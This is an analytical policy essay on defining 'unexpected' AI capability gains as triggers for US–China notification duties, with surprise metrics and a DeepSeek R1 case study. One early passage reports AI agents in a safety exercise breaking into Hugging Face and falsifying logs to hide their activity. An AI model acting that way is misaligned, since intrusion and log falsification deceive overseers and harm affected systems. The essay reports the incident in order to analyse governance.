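# Unexpected AI capability gains: the world frontier or a state's expectations of its rivals as the baseline for notification

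## Warning another state about AI: the duty and what can set it off

A notification duty requires a state to tell another state, or an international body, about a specified kind of event. Treaties impose such duties for nuclear accidents, certain missile launches and outbreaks of disease. The notifying state is the one where the event occurs, and the receiving state is the one it must tell. The trigger is the condition that activates the duty, such as a release of radioactive material that may cross a border. A clear trigger settles in advance whether the other side has a right to know, so officials don't have to decide this during a crisis.

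A hotline is a means of communication and carries no such obligation. The line that Washington and Moscow set up in 1963 let their leaders exchange messages quickly in an emergency but left each free to stay silent. A notification duty removes that freedom for the events it covers. Hotlines and notification duties often go together because a state with a duty to warn needs some way to send the warning, but it can also send it through its embassy.

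Domestic incident reporting, from a company to its own government, has to come before notification between states in the case of AI, because private companies build most of the advanced systems. Paul Triolo, a specialist in China and technology policy at the consultancy DGA-Albright Stonebridge Group, told the US broadcaster VOA that Washington and Beijing would each need a domestic system obliging the major AI companies to report serious incidents, and would then have to agree on a threshold for notifying each other. An international trigger therefore depends largely on domestic rules, because a government may have nothing to pass on if no law obliges companies to tell it when a new model turns out far more capable than planned.

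The frontier is the best capability that any AI system in the world has reached at a given time. It differs from one skill to another, since the strongest system at writing software may not be the strongest at biology. A baseline is the level or forecast against which somebody judges whether a gain is unexpected. Suppose the best system in the world completes 60 per cent of the tasks in a test of hacking skill, and a new one completes 75 per cent. The new system has passed the frontier. Its result would surprise someone who had forecast 62 per cent for that month, but not someone who had forecast 75.

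### The US–China incident channel

The United States and China have been working towards an arrangement for AI warnings since the spring of 2026. In May, during President Trump's visit to China, he and President Xi agreed that their governments would hold talks on AI, the Chinese foreign ministry confirmed (Xinhua, *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI*, 2026). On 20 September, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who leads U.S. economic talks with China, proposed an alert system to Chinese officials in Manhattan. The system would cover AI incidents that amount to national security threats, according to Stan's *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (2026). Stanciuc's *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (2026) reported that the proposal excluded chip export controls and that Beijing had not yet said whether it would accept.

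Recent events had given the American and Chinese governments a reason to talk. During a safety exercise, nearly 700 AI agents, programs that carry out tasks online without step-by-step human direction, had broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The agents ran on models from the US company OpenAI and tried to hide their activity by falsifying logs. Australia later said that an OpenAI agent had breached a government health data portal. *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, an AFP report in The Straits Times, cites an article by the researcher Christopher LaRoche in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists. LaRoche wrote that if such agents got into sensitive American or Chinese infrastructure, it is unclear how either government would assure the other that no deliberate attack was under way.

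The White House announced the result of the September talks on 25 September, at the end of Xi's state visit to Washington, and the Chinese State Council followed a day later. ChinaTechNews's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) prints both texts. In the American text, the countries establish a "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" on risks and benefits and agree to set up "a bilateral communication channel for SI incidents". "Super intelligence" here is Trump's preferred name for AI in general, though elsewhere it often means a system that surpasses human beings. The Chinese text uses "AI" throughout and places the next exchange "in November 2026", where the White House wrote "by November 2026". Each government published one sentence about the channel, and the two sentences match.

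Neither sentence creates a notification duty. The governments agreed to establish a channel, but neither committed to using it in any given case. Stan noted that the White House left "incident" undefined in its fact sheet, and the Chinese sentence is no more specific. Neither sentence sets a time limit or lists what a warning should contain.

A few days later, China's Commerce Ministry said that Vice Premier He Lifeng and Bessent would establish the dialogue under the existing mechanism for economic and trade consultations, and that the two had already held a first session during the talks of 20 to 23 September, according to Global Times' *China, US agree to convene the next AI dialogue*. The dialogue therefore began before the November talks, which the press has often taken to be the first. Yeni Şafak's *China calls US AI dialogue 'important pathway' for global governance*, for instance,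 described them as inaugural. The arrangement also makes trade negotiators responsible for AI warnings. Military contacts run separately, and the governments agreed at the same summit to speed up work on crisis communications between their militaries, as ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026) reported.

Bessent described the channel again on 10 November, in prepared remarks to the National Committee on US-China Relations in New York. He said the two sides had agreed on a direct channel for alerting each other to serious incidents. He also expected them to exchange "best practices for evaluating and testing advanced models before their release", as quoted in The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Such an exchange concerns methods, so a government could explain in detail how it tests a model for dangerous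 skills without disclosing how any particular model scored.

According to Bessent, as reported in EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026), either side should be able to send prompt warnings about serious incidents involving its own models. "Should be able to" describes a hotline that the states may use, rather than a duty to warn. The reference to a side's own models suggests that the warning would come from the state where the developer sits. This matters a good deal for autonomous agents. The breach that Australia reported happened on an Australian system, but the company best placed to explain it was American. It is easier to tell which state should warn of a capability gain, because the gain usually happens in one developer's laboratory and has no foreign victim who might notice it first.

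EconoTimes observed on 17 November that the public statements leave out who would staff the channel and what would follow an alert. Triolo thought the channel would need dedicated technical staff, perhaps in the two countries' existing AI safety institutions or in new regulatory bodies. Melanie Sisson of the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, told VOA that both leaders should quickly learn of an incident affecting nuclear command and control. Neither government has publicly adopted these outside experts' views.

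The two governments have also set different limits. Michael Kratsios, who directs the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, wrote after the September summit that dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance". The Chinese foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun called the talks an important pathway and said that the United Nations should have the central role in governing AI. This disagreement affects the form a notification duty could take. Washington might agree to warn Beijing but refuse to report to an international body, even if the trigger were the same.

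The presidents met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, alongside the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation summit. The Chinese account included a pledge to cooperate more on AI, but The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row* reported no major breakthrough. Trump spoke against global rules that might constrain AI and Xi urged the two countries to coordinate on safety, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). The one concrete point came from Bessent, who said on 20 November that the presidents had agreed to keep humans involved in any military decision that uses AI. That commitment concerns how the two states use AI. Bessent did not mention the incident channel in the remarks that Reuters reported, carried in AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent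 says* (2026).

Whether the Shenzhen meeting was itself the promised November exchange is open to interpretation. The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026) had read the White House's words that way in September. But *中美人工智慧對話 登場* (roughly, "US–China AI dialogue takes the stage"), from the Taiwanese news site 聯合新聞網, reported that the two sides had confirmed a separate session for 27 November and were preparing for it through the trade mechanism and several rounds of contact over the agenda and participants. That report is the only source for the date. As of 21 November the session had not yet taken place, and neither the summit nor the preparations had produced a published definition of an incident, a list of contact points or a procedure.

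### What states would have to report

The official texts give little detail about possible triggers, so most of it has come from outside experts. Triolo thinks a likely trigger would be an autonomous agent gaining unauthorised access to websites or other internet resources in either country. Kyle Chan, also of Brookings, expected the two sides to concentrate on incidents that do grave damage to people, property or the economy, for instance if an AI system accidentally launched a cyberattack that forced a hospital to close. Stephen Wu, the founder of an investment fund, asked AFP whether an "incident" would include a stolen model, an AI-enabled intrusion or a market crash. All of these events have a victim who could in principle confirm afterwards that they had occurred.

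More formal proposals cover somewhat more than harm. The researcher Christian Ruhl has proposed an AI incidents agreement that would include major training runs, the long computations that produce a new model. In 2026, the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a US think tank, published its own proposals, and Gomez and colleagues set out eight criteria for escalation. All three focus on incidents or listed acts.

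Ruhl's inclusion of training runs comes closest to a capability trigger, because a state would give notice before anything had gone wrong. A developer also knows the size of a run before starting it, so officials could set the trigger at an amount of computation and apply it without asking what anyone had predicted. But computation is an input and doesn't reliably indicate what a model can do. A very large run can produce a disappointing model, and a comparatively small one can produce a model that startles foreign observers, as the Chinese company DeepSeek's R1 did in early 2025. A trigger based on size might miss the model that startled observers, even though it would require a warning about the disappointing one.

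Two other formulations come close to describing an unexpected capability gain but stop short of it. Sisson divided possible incidents into deliberate attacks using AI and a second group of accidents or unexpected behaviour during AI research. But behaviour is what a system does, while a capability is what it could do if asked. Sisson's description would cover a model that breaks out of its test environment using a skill its developers did not know it had, but probably not one that shows the same skill in an orderly test and stays where it is. Bessent has spoken of protocols for dealing with uncontrollable agents and with the spread of cyber and biological weapons capabilities to non-state actors. The second item concerns the spread of capabilities rather than their development, so it would not cover a laboratory that develops such a capability and keeps it secure.

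No published agreement between states appears to treat an unexpected capability gain alone as a trigger for notification. Such a trigger could plausibly help, because warning of a new hacking ability, rather than only of incidents, could give the receiving state time to repair its systems before an attack shuts down a hospital, for example. The warning might also calm a government that would otherwise learn of the advance from its spies and assume the worst. But the notifying state would be disclosing an advantage to a competitor before any harm had obliged it to. Triolo said that even a channel confined to incidents would last only if the two sides could protect sensitive information. Test results for an unreleased model are more sensitive than most accounts of an accident.

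The word "unexpected" would also be difficult to define. Negotiators could tie "serious", the vague term Bessent uses for incidents, to something countable, such as deaths, financial losses or hours without electricity. They could not do the same for "unexpected", because what counts as unexpected depends on a forecast, and each party has its own. The developer may have seen the result coming for months from its smaller experiments, while its own government may have known nothing. Officials in the receiving state may have been watching a different company, or may have assumed that the developer's whole country was a year behind.

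The US–China talks already involve assumptions of that last kind. Chan told AFP that Trump's confidence in an American lead gives him more leeway to approve discussions with Beijing. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, a former National Security Council official, said that China remains close enough to believe it can catch up. If a Chinese laboratory then matched the best American system, many people in Washington would be astonished, even though the frontier had not moved. Chinese officials who had followed the project from the start might see no unexpected event to report. Before a state could promise to give notice of unexpected gains, the parties would have to agree on whose expectations count, which the incident proposals never had to settle.

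## Two meanings of an unexpected capability gain

The observer is the person, company, government or other body whose expectations determine whether a capability gain counts as unexpected. The National Academies' *Preventing Technology Surprise* (2026), a study of the US Army's research programmes, describes surprise as a mismatch between what people expect and what they experience. Itti and Baldi write in *Bayesian Surprise Attracts Human Attention* that the same data can surprise some observers more than others, and can surprise the same observer more at some times than at others. A model that would have amazed its own engineers two years earlier may not surprise them by the time they finish it.

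### Measuring surprise

Researchers have no agreed measure of surprise. Modirshanechi, Brea and Gerstner (2022), in *A taxonomy of surprise definitions*, compared 18 mathematical definitions from neuroscience and related fields. One of the simplest is surprisal, which depends only on the probability p that the observer gave to the event before it happened. *Measuring surprisal in sound sequences* states it as:

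surprisal = −log₂(p)

The unit of surprise is the bit. An event the observer thought certain carries 0 bits, one the observer gave a 50 per cent chance carries 1 bit, and each further halving of the probability adds another. Suppose two analysts forecast whether a laboratory will pass a difficult hacking test by December. One gives it a 5 per cent chance and the other 50 per cent. If the laboratory passes, the result carries 4.3 bits for the sceptical analyst and 1 bit for the other.

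Real forecasters differ in the same way. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute collected predictions from 169 people, including subject experts and "superforecasters", who have a strong record of predicting events in general. AI systems reached gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025. According to the institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, superforecasters had given that outcome a 2.3 per cent chance and experts 8.6 per cent, equivalent to 5.4 and 3.5 bits of surprise. On MMLU, a broad test of academic knowledge, the two groups had given the achieved result a 7.2 and 25 per cent chance, or 3.8 and 2 bits.

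When the outcome is a score, surprisal is best calculated from the probability of a result at least as high as the one that occurred. Any exact score, such as 71.3 per cent, was improbable in advance, even if it falls in the middle of the range the observer expected.

A second limitation is that surprisal measures only how predictable an event was, as *Salience and Attention in Surprisal-Based Accounts of Language Processing* points out, and ignores how relevant it is. Itti and Baldi measure instead how far an event changes the observer's beliefs. The observer begins with a probability for each of several hypotheses about the world (M) and revises these probabilities on seeing new data (D). Bayesian surprise is the distance between the old and the new beliefs, which they calculate with a standard formula, the Kullback–Leibler divergence. For a list of separate hypotheses, it is:

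Bayesian surprise = sum over all M of P(M | D) × log₂ [P(M | D) / P(M)]

Suppose an observer is 90 per cent confident that a rival is a year behind the frontier and sees a 10 per cent chance that it has caught up. The rival then releases a model on a public holiday, which the observer had thought 2 per cent likely in either case. The surprisal is 5.6 bits, but the holiday release is no evidence of the rival's position, so the observer's beliefs stay at 90 and 10 per cent and the Bayesian surprise is zero.

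Now suppose the rival matches the frontier on a hard test. The observer had given this a 1 per cent chance if the rival was a year behind and a 50 per cent chance if it had caught up, or 5.9 per cent overall. The surprisal is 4.1 bits, lower than for the holiday release. But the probability that the rival has caught up rises from 10 to 85 per cent, and the Bayesian surprise is 2.2 bits.

Itti and Baldi tested their measure by tracking the eye movements of eight people watching video clips. The measure predicted where people looked better than five others did, including one that picks out unusual features of the image. The experiment concerned split-second attention, so it offers little evidence about how governments react to news. The idea is still relevant, because a receiving state mainly wants to hear about events that would change its view of a rival. In practice, though, a government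 calculating Bayesian surprise would have to write down its probabilities for every hypothesis about the rival, and it would be very unlikely to share them with that rival. A forecast of a single test score is much easier to write down and check.

### What the expectation is about, and who holds it

The statement that a new model "took the world by surprise" leaves unclear who was wrong and whether they had underestimated the best AI systems in general or only the company that made this one. An intelligence agency in Washington and a ministry in Beijing can each forecast both the best system anywhere and the best system from one Chinese company. A new model may exceed one of these four forecasts and fall well within the other three.

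A notification duty that used the present frontier as its baseline would require a warning about every improvement on it, including those everyone had expected. To cover only surprises, the duty would have to use someone's forecast of where the frontier will be instead.

Defence planners have sorted surprises differently. The National Academies' *Avoiding Technology Surprise for Tomorrow's Warfighter*, the report of a 2009 symposium, noted that "technology surprise" had no standard definition and gave one from the US Defense Intelligence Agency, which listed major breakthroughs, secret progress by another party, progress that comes sooner than expected, and new uses of existing technology. The Defense Science Board's *2008 Summer Study on Capability Surprise* listed similar sources: scientific breakthrough, rapid fielding and operational innovation.

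What the agency calls a breakthrough is close to a surprise about the frontier, while secret progress is a surprise about one party. The symposium's example of secret progress was the American discovery, at the end of the Cold War, that the Soviet Union was still producing biological agents, which Moscow had pledged to stop more than 21 years earlier. That discovery would have shocked Washington even if the agents had been no more advanced than older ones. The agency lists the ways a surprise can come about without stating who is surprised, so the reader has to assume it is the United States.

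More exact definitions need a test, a date, a forecast from a named observer and a cut-off. A convenient cut-off is the forecast's 95th percentile, the level that the observer thinks the result has a 5 per cent chance of exceeding.

- A gain is a **frontier-relative surprise** if it exceeds the 95th percentile of the observer's forecast for the best system anywhere.
- A gain is a **rival-relative surprise** if it exceeds the 95th percentile of the observer's forecast for the best system of the actor that achieved it.

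"Rival" here covers any actor whose progress the observer forecasts, including a friendly one. The observer gave a result above the 95th percentile at most a 5 per cent chance, so reaching that level conveys at least about 4.3 bits of information. The choice of cut-off can change whether a result counts as a surprise. With the 95th percentile, the mathematics gold was a frontier-relative surprise for the superforecasters, who gave it a 2.3 per cent chance, but not for the experts, who gave it 8.6 per cent. With the 90th percentile, it would have been a surprise for both groups.

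Both definitions compare the gain with a forecast, so a gain can qualify before the observer has heard of it. A duty to notify is useful only until the observer finds out. Participants in the 2009 symposium observed that a target may recognise a surprise long after the event. Victims of identity theft, unlike those of a bombing, may not find out for years.

### How the two kinds of surprise are related

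For a single observer with consistent beliefs, every frontier-relative surprise is also a rival-relative surprise. To prove this, let B be the best score that one developer will have reached by a given date, and F the best score that anyone will have reached by then. F includes that developer's scores, so it is at least as high as B whatever happens.

If F stays at or below some level x, then B must also stay at or below x. A consistent observer therefore has to think the outcome for B at least as likely as the outcome for F:

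P(B ≤ x) ≥ P(F ≤ x)

Let x be the 95th percentile of the observer's forecast for F. The observer gives at least a 95 per cent chance that F will not exceed x, and so must give at least the same chance that B will not exceed x. The 95th percentile for B therefore cannot be higher than x, so any score that beats the cut-off for the whole world also beats the cut-off for the developer.

A rival-relative surprise need not be a frontier surprise. Suppose that an observer's 95th percentile forecast is 70 points for the best system anywhere, 68 for the leading developer and 50 for a developer that the observer thinks is behind. If the trailing developer scores 60, this is only a rival-relative surprise, whereas a score of 75 would also be a frontier surprise. The leader's cut-off is only two points below the frontier cut-off, and the two would be the same if the observer were sure that the leader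 would stay in front.

The rival-relative definition can also produce many more surprises. Suppose an observer makes sound monthly forecasts for ten developers on one test, so that results exceed the forecast's 95th percentile no more than one time in twenty. Those 120 forecasts a year would produce up to six rival-relative surprises on average. Twelve monthly forecasts of the frontier would produce at most 0.6 on average, or about one every twenty months. Governments would watch several skills, which would multiply both figures.

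The proof assumes that one observer made both forecasts at the same time, for the same test and date, and with the same cut-off. It can fail if different observers made them. Suppose, in the mathematics example, that the experts had put 6 of their 8.6 percentage points on one particular company winning gold by 2025, and that this company did so. Its result would have been a frontier-relative surprise for the superforecasters but not a rival-relative surprise for the experts, whose 6 per cent forecast for that company was above the 5 per cent cut-off.

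A treaty could create the same mismatch if it used a public panel's forecast of the frontier and the receiving state's forecast of its rival. If the receiving state has good spies inside a foreign laboratory, it may expect more from that laboratory than the panel expects from the whole world. A large gain there would then surprise the panel but not the state.

The proof can also fail within one government. An agency may have one team that follows AI in general and another that follows China. If they never compare their figures, the China team could set a higher cut-off for one Chinese company than the general team sets for all companies together. The agency's beliefs would then be inconsistent, even though it counts as a single observer.

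### Records and surprises

A record is a gain that takes one actor's system past the previous frontier, whether or not anyone expected it. A gain can be a record even if no one else observes it, but outsiders can check a claimed record only against the public frontier, meaning the best published results. Sputnik set a record as the first artificial satellite, but Lehman's *Sputnik Like Events* counts it among the technological surprises that were not totally unexpected.

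Itti and Baldi make a similar distinction between what is unusual and what is surprising. A light that keeps blinking against a still background remains unusual, but it surprises the viewer only briefly. In much the same way, if a developer sets a new record every two months, people who follow the field soon stop being surprised, even though each record is still unusual.

A gain that exceeds an observer's forecast for the world frontier is normally also a record. The frontier cannot fall, so an observer who knows its current level will forecast at least that level, and any result above the forecast will also be above the current frontier. This may not hold if the forecast is out of date. If an observer expected at most 70 points, one developer reaches 80 and another then reaches 75, the 75 exceeds the old forecast but does not set a record.

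An actor's gain can be a record or not, and the observer may or may not have expected it of that actor. This gives four combinations:

| | Expected of that actor | Not expected of that actor |
|---|---|---|
| **Record** | Google's Gemini 3, late 2025 | Gold-medal level in mathematics, July 2025 |
| **No record** | DeepSeek V4, April 2026 | DeepSeek R1, January 2025 |

Gemini 3 moved ahead of competing models on many public tests. The Deep View's *Prediction markets* reports that traders betting on AI had favoured Gemini well before this release, and that the release led OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, to declare a "code red". The bets were on which company would have the best model at the end of the year, so they do not show how high a score the traders expected. The odds also changed a good deal during 2025. For two weeks in March, around the time xAI released Grok 3, traders gave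 Grok a 35 per cent chance and placed it ahead of Gemini and ChatGPT. A Google lead would have seemed less likely then than later in the year, so whether a gain is unexpected depends on the date of the forecast as well as on the observer.

The mathematics gold was a record that few forecasters had expected so soon. The superforecasters gave a 2.3 per cent chance that any AI system would achieve it by then. They could not consistently have given any one developer a higher chance, so for them the result was a rival-relative surprise whoever achieved it. But a record can be unexpected from its developer and still fall within forecasts for the frontier. This would happen if a developer that everyone considered a follower reached the level expected of the leader a few weeks before the leader did.

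DeepSeek's V4 set no record and caused little surprise. In the company's own tests, its strongest version was only slightly behind American models from three to six months earlier, according to the Hindustan Times' *Why DeepSeek’s new model has been met with a shrug*. Lian Jye Su, chief analyst at the research firm Omdia, said the release "followed a rather predictable path", and markets barely reacted, as Deccan Herald's *AI Model Release* reported. Share prices are an imperfect guide to what governments expected, because investors care about profits and may ignore a gain that worries an intelligence agency. R1 had also fallen slightly short of the best Western systems, but few foreign observers had expected such results from the then little-known DeepSeek. Expectations of the company had therefore changed within about fifteen months.

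### Level, cost, date and means

A gain can also be unexpected in some respect other than the level reached. The date is the simplest of these to handle, because a score that is surprisingly high for its date has also come surprisingly early. The best score so far never falls, so an observer must give the same probability to its being at least 80 points at the end of June as to its reaching 80 points by then. The forecasting tournament used dates for its mathematics question, asking forecasters for the year in which an AI would win gold.

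Observers need to forecast cost separately, because they may correctly predict a model's score and still be wrong by a factor of ten about what the developer spent. Unlike a score, a cost is surprising here when it is unusually low. The relevant frontier is the lowest cost at which anyone has reached a given level of capability, so a model can set a cost record without setting a record for its score. DeepSeek said that it had spent about $6 million on training its AI in 2025, but its technical paper on V4 gives no such estimate, the Hindustan Times noted. An observer judging V4 by its cost would therefore have to estimate the figure.

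How a developer achieves a capability can matter even if the score and the cost are as expected. DeepSeek adapted V4 to run best on chips from the Chinese company Huawei, while the United States restricts China's access to the most advanced American chips. The Hindustan Times wrote that DeepSeek had reportedly also tried to train the model on Huawei chips but had to return to chips from the American company Nvidia. If the attempt had succeeded, V4 could have shown Washington that its export controls were less effective than it had thought, even with the same scores. Alfredo Montufar-Helu of the consultancy Ankura China Advisors told Reuters that the important question was now whether China could keep advancing, potentially with its own chips.

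Some surprises involve no capability gain. During the Second World War, British aircraft confused German radar by dropping strips of metal known as chaff. According to the National Academies, the Germans already understood the method and had tested something similar, but abandoned the project for fear that the British would learn of it and develop a countermeasure. They were wrong about what the British would do with a technique that both sides could use. A duty to give notice of capability gains would not have covered chaff under any definition of "unexpected".

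## DeepSeek in early 2025: who was surprised, and by what

DeepSeek belongs to High-Flyer, a Chinese hedge fund that trades by algorithm. By mid-2022 the fund had bought more than 10,000 of Nvidia's A100 chips, then the most advanced AI chips in the world. Only four other companies in China had as many. Even so, few people in the West outside the AI field had heard of DeepSeek before its releases in the winter of 2024–25, according to *DeepSeek, Huawei, Export Controls, and the Future of the U.S.-China AI Race*, an analysis by the Washington think tank CSIS.

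In December 2024 DeepSeek released V3, a general-purpose language model. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) compared V3 with OpenAI's GPT-4o and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and put its training cost at $5.576 million. DeepSeek also published V3's weights, the numbers a model learns in training, so anyone with enough computing power could run or modify it. On 20 January 2025, the day of President Trump's second inauguration, DeepSeek released R1, a reasoning model, which works through a problem in many written steps before it answers. OpenAI had introduced its first reasoning model, o1, in September 2024.

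Investors did not react until a week after R1 came out, and about a month after DeepSeek published the cost of V3. By 27 January DeepSeek's app had overtaken ChatGPT as the most downloaded free app in Apple's American store. That day Nvidia's shares fell 17 per cent, taking a record $600 billion off the company's value. The journalist Garrison Lovely put the total losses at nearly $1 trillion, mostly in American companies that supply AI infrastructure.

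Trump said the same day that DeepSeek "should be a wake-up call for our industries", according to Fox Business' *DeepSeek is the newest front in the AI competition*. He also congratulated the company and said that cheaper AI was in everyone's interest. His AI adviser, David Sacks, accused DeepSeek of distillation, or training a model on another model's outputs. Fortune (2025) reported that Sacks expected American companies to take steps against such "copycat models" but gave no details of the evidence. OpenAI repeated the accusation a year later in a memo to Congress, according to FDD's *OpenAI Alleges China’s DeepSeek Stole its Intellectual Property* (2026).

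Commentators drew opposite lessons for American policy. Brookings' *DeepSeek shows the limits of US export controls on AI chips* (2025), published on 29 January, argued that the controls might be speeding up China's progress by forcing its engineers to use chips more efficiently. On the same day Dario Amodei, chief executive of DeepSeek's competitor Anthropic, argued in *On DeepSeek and Export Controls* (2025) that the controls now mattered even more.

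### R1's scores against o1 and o3

DeepSeek trained two reasoning models from V3's base model. The first, R1-Zero, learned by trial and error, with no worked solutions to copy. For each question it wrote 16 answers, and a program rewarded those that had the right final result and the required format. Training made the model more likely to produce answers like those that scored above the group's average. R1-Zero's answers were hard to read and sometimes mixed English with Chinese, so DeepSeek trained R1 with extra stages, including examples of readable reasoning.

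R1-Zero and OpenAI's o1 are easiest to compare on the 2024 AIME, a mathematics competition for strong American high-school students. R1-Zero's accuracy rose during training from 15.6 to 77.9 per cent, according to the revised version of DeepSeek's paper, *DeepSeek-R1* (2025). It reached 86.7 per cent when the researchers took the most common of 16 answers to each question. OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024) gives o1's scores as 74.4 per cent with one answer and 83.3 per cent with the most common of 64. The 2024 competition had 30 questions across two papers, so R1-Zero led by about one question.

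But o1 no longer held the best published scores when R1 came out. OpenAI had announced its successor, o3, on 20 December. The table combines scores from Neowin's *OpenAI introduces o3 and o3 Mini reasoning models* and from *Live blog*, in which the software developer Willison (2024) copied scores from OpenAI's charts.

| Test | o1 | o3 |
|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 (mathematics) | 83.3% | 96.7% |
| GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) | 78.0% | 87.7% |
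| Codeforces (competitive programming, rating) | 1,891 | 2,727 |
| SWE-bench Verified (repairing software) | 48.9% | 71.7% |
| ARC-AGI (visual puzzles, highest computing budget) | 32% | 87.5% |

R1 did not pass the public frontier. Amodei wrote that R1 had "similar results" to o1, and a model at o1's level was well behind o3 on all five tests. Even R1-Zero's best AIME score amounts to 26 of 30 questions, compared with 29 for o3. The policy researchers Heim and Huang pointed out in the newsletter ChinaTalk that leading American companies keep their best capabilities private, so the true frontier may have been higher still.

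However, only safety testers could use o3 in January, and R1 was roughly level with the best models already on general release. DeepSeek could also claim records within narrower groups. Its researchers described V3 as the strongest open base model then available, and as the best at mathematics among models that do not reason at length. In *The Real Lesson of DeepSeek's R1*, Miles Brundage, who had previously worked at OpenAI, called R1 the most capable open-source model.

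An observer who followed only the world frontier had more reason to be surprised in December 2024, when OpenAI announced o3, than in January 2025, when DeepSeek released R1. ARC-AGI scores had taken four years to rise from 0 to 5 per cent, and o3 then scored 75.7 per cent within the test's standard budget. François Chollet, co-founder of the ARC Prize, called this a "surprising and important step-function increase" (quoted in Willison, 2024). R1 did not extend that advance, so the surprise it caused must have had another source.

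### What the $5.6 million paid for

The cost figure came from a simple multiplication. Training V3 took 2.788 million hours of work by Nvidia H800 chips, and the researchers assumed that renting one such chip costs $2 an hour:

2,788,000 chip-hours × $2 = $5.576 million

About 96 per cent of those hours went on pre-training, in which the model learns from a huge body of text. DeepSeek completed this stage in less than two months on 2,048 chips. The remaining hours went on extending the length of text the model could handle ($238,000) and on post-training ($10,000).

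The researchers said plainly that the total left out earlier research and experiments on architectures, algorithms and data. Heim and Huang said it also left out the costs of staff, data acquisition and infrastructure. PYMNTS's *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei* reported that Bank of America called the figure "misleading" because of such omissions. The assumed rent also differs from what DeepSeek would have paid to buy the chips. SemiAnalysis, a consulting firm, estimated that DeepSeek and High-Flyer had spent $1.63 billion on servers, but it relied on anonymous sources, and the servers were also used for work other than training V3.

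Many readers nevertheless took $5.6 million as the full cost of R1, which DeepSeek had trained later. The blogger Zvi objected to this in *DeepSeek* and thought American commentators had largely misled themselves. Some coverage also confused the cost of building a model with the price of using it. Lovely's comparison, that R1 was about 27 times cheaper to use than o1, doesn't show what either company spent on development.

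Distillation could be another hidden cost. If DeepSeek did train on OpenAI's outputs, it benefited from spending that does not appear in its own accounts. But this wouldn't make its results false. CSIS rejected the claim that the results were propaganda, noting that researchers at American universities had already reproduced some of the findings on V3 and R1.

### What each group had expected

OpenAI's forecast is the only one in these accounts made before DeepSeek's breakthrough. Katrina Mulligan, who manages the company's relations with military and intelligence officials, described it at a conference in June 2025, as The Washington Times (2025) reported. She said that before OpenAI released its first reasoning model, her team told senior American officials that the company believed it was four to six months ahead of its competitors. Those briefed included people from the National Security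 Council and the Department of Energy. DeepSeek's breakthrough came five months later. OpenAI had not expected a Chinese laboratory to be the first to catch up, and Mulligan called this a jarring moment for the company, its competitors and the government.

By this account, OpenAI correctly predicted how long its lead would last but not who would end it. Mulligan was speaking from memory nearly a year after the briefing, and she had an interest in showing that her company's advice had been sound. The estimate also looks less accurate if catching up means having any working reasoning model. Willison's live blog of 20 December already listed three from other companies: two Chinese models, DeepSeek's R1-Lite-Preview and Qwen's QwQ, and Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking. DeepSeek's had appeared in November, about two months after o1-preview.

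Staff at other AI companies seem to have been less surprised. Amodei wrote that V3 should have made people take notice in December and that Anthropic "certainly did". On a Hoover Institution podcast (2025), the political scientist Elizabeth Economy recalled that the news had surprised her and some of the other China specialists at a meeting in southern California, while representatives of American AI companies there said they had been tracking DeepSeek for some time. Amy Zegart, also a political scientist, said on the same podcast that none of the AI faculty at a meeting of Stanford's AI institute a few weeks after the release had found DeepSeek surprising, because computer scientists had followed it for a couple of years. She said it did surprise markets, investors and the CIA.

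These meetings all took place after the event, when experts had a motive to say they had seen it coming. The podcast dates from July, so Zegart and Economy were recalling them months later. *Brief analysis of DeepSeek R1 and its implications for Generative AI* (2025), a technical review by a researcher at Britain's Alan Turing Institute, acknowledges this problem more openly. V3 uses a "mixture of experts" design, which divides the model into specialised parts and activates only some of them for each piece of text. Google had used the method in 2020, and DeepSeek had published its own version in January 2024. The review therefore concludes that V3 did not come out of nowhere, but adds that this judgement was made with "20/20 hindsight".

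The published record better supports those who claimed they had been following DeepSeek. Heim and Huang noted that test results for an early version of R1 had been public since November. The December report on V3 also named R1, because DeepSeek had used R1-series models to improve V3's reasoning. Anyone who read that report knew that DeepSeek had a working reasoning model and had less reason to be shocked in January. The record does not show how many experts read it, or how high a score they would have predicted.

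Not all China specialists shared Economy's surprise. Heim and Huang, who work on Chinese AI and computing power, wrote that it was "not surprising" that V3 had needed less computation, since algorithms have always become more efficient over time. Whether an analyst was surprised seems to have depended on whether they followed DeepSeek's technical papers. Someone who studied Chinese politics or foreign policy could know the country well without ever having come across the company.

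Ben Thompson, who writes the technology newsletter Stratechery, compared the reaction to DeepSeek with the reaction to Huawei's Mate 60 Pro in 2023. Huawei, a Chinese company under strict American export controls, had released the phone with a 7-nanometre processor from the Chinese chipmaker SMIC. The processor did not match Taiwan's most advanced chips. In a passage quoted by ICLE, an American research centre, Thompson wrote that it "wasn't a surprise for those paying close attention", because SMIC had made a 7-nanometre chip a year earlier. Washington still reacted in a way he called "overwrought" and imposed further restrictions.

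Thompson made the point about Huawei in September 2023, long before DeepSeek's success could have prompted it. Outsiders could also have checked the earlier SMIC chip at the time. In both episodes, a Chinese company announced a product that fell short of the world's best, specialists had already seen evidence that it was coming, and officials treated the announcement as news. The evidence preceded the announcement by about a year for Huawei and two months for R1.

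Investors were the most visibly surprised, but it is hard to tell from share prices what they had expected of DeepSeek. A small company appeared to have matched expensive American models for a few million dollars, and some investors concluded that the industry would need fewer of Nvidia's chips. They may have had no opinion about Chinese laboratories. The cost figure had been available for a month before they sold, which also counts against the idea that they were reacting to the first news of a technical advance. DeepSeek's popularity among ordinary users may have done more to draw their attention. Nvidia's share price later recovered most of its losses, which suggests that many investors changed their minds.

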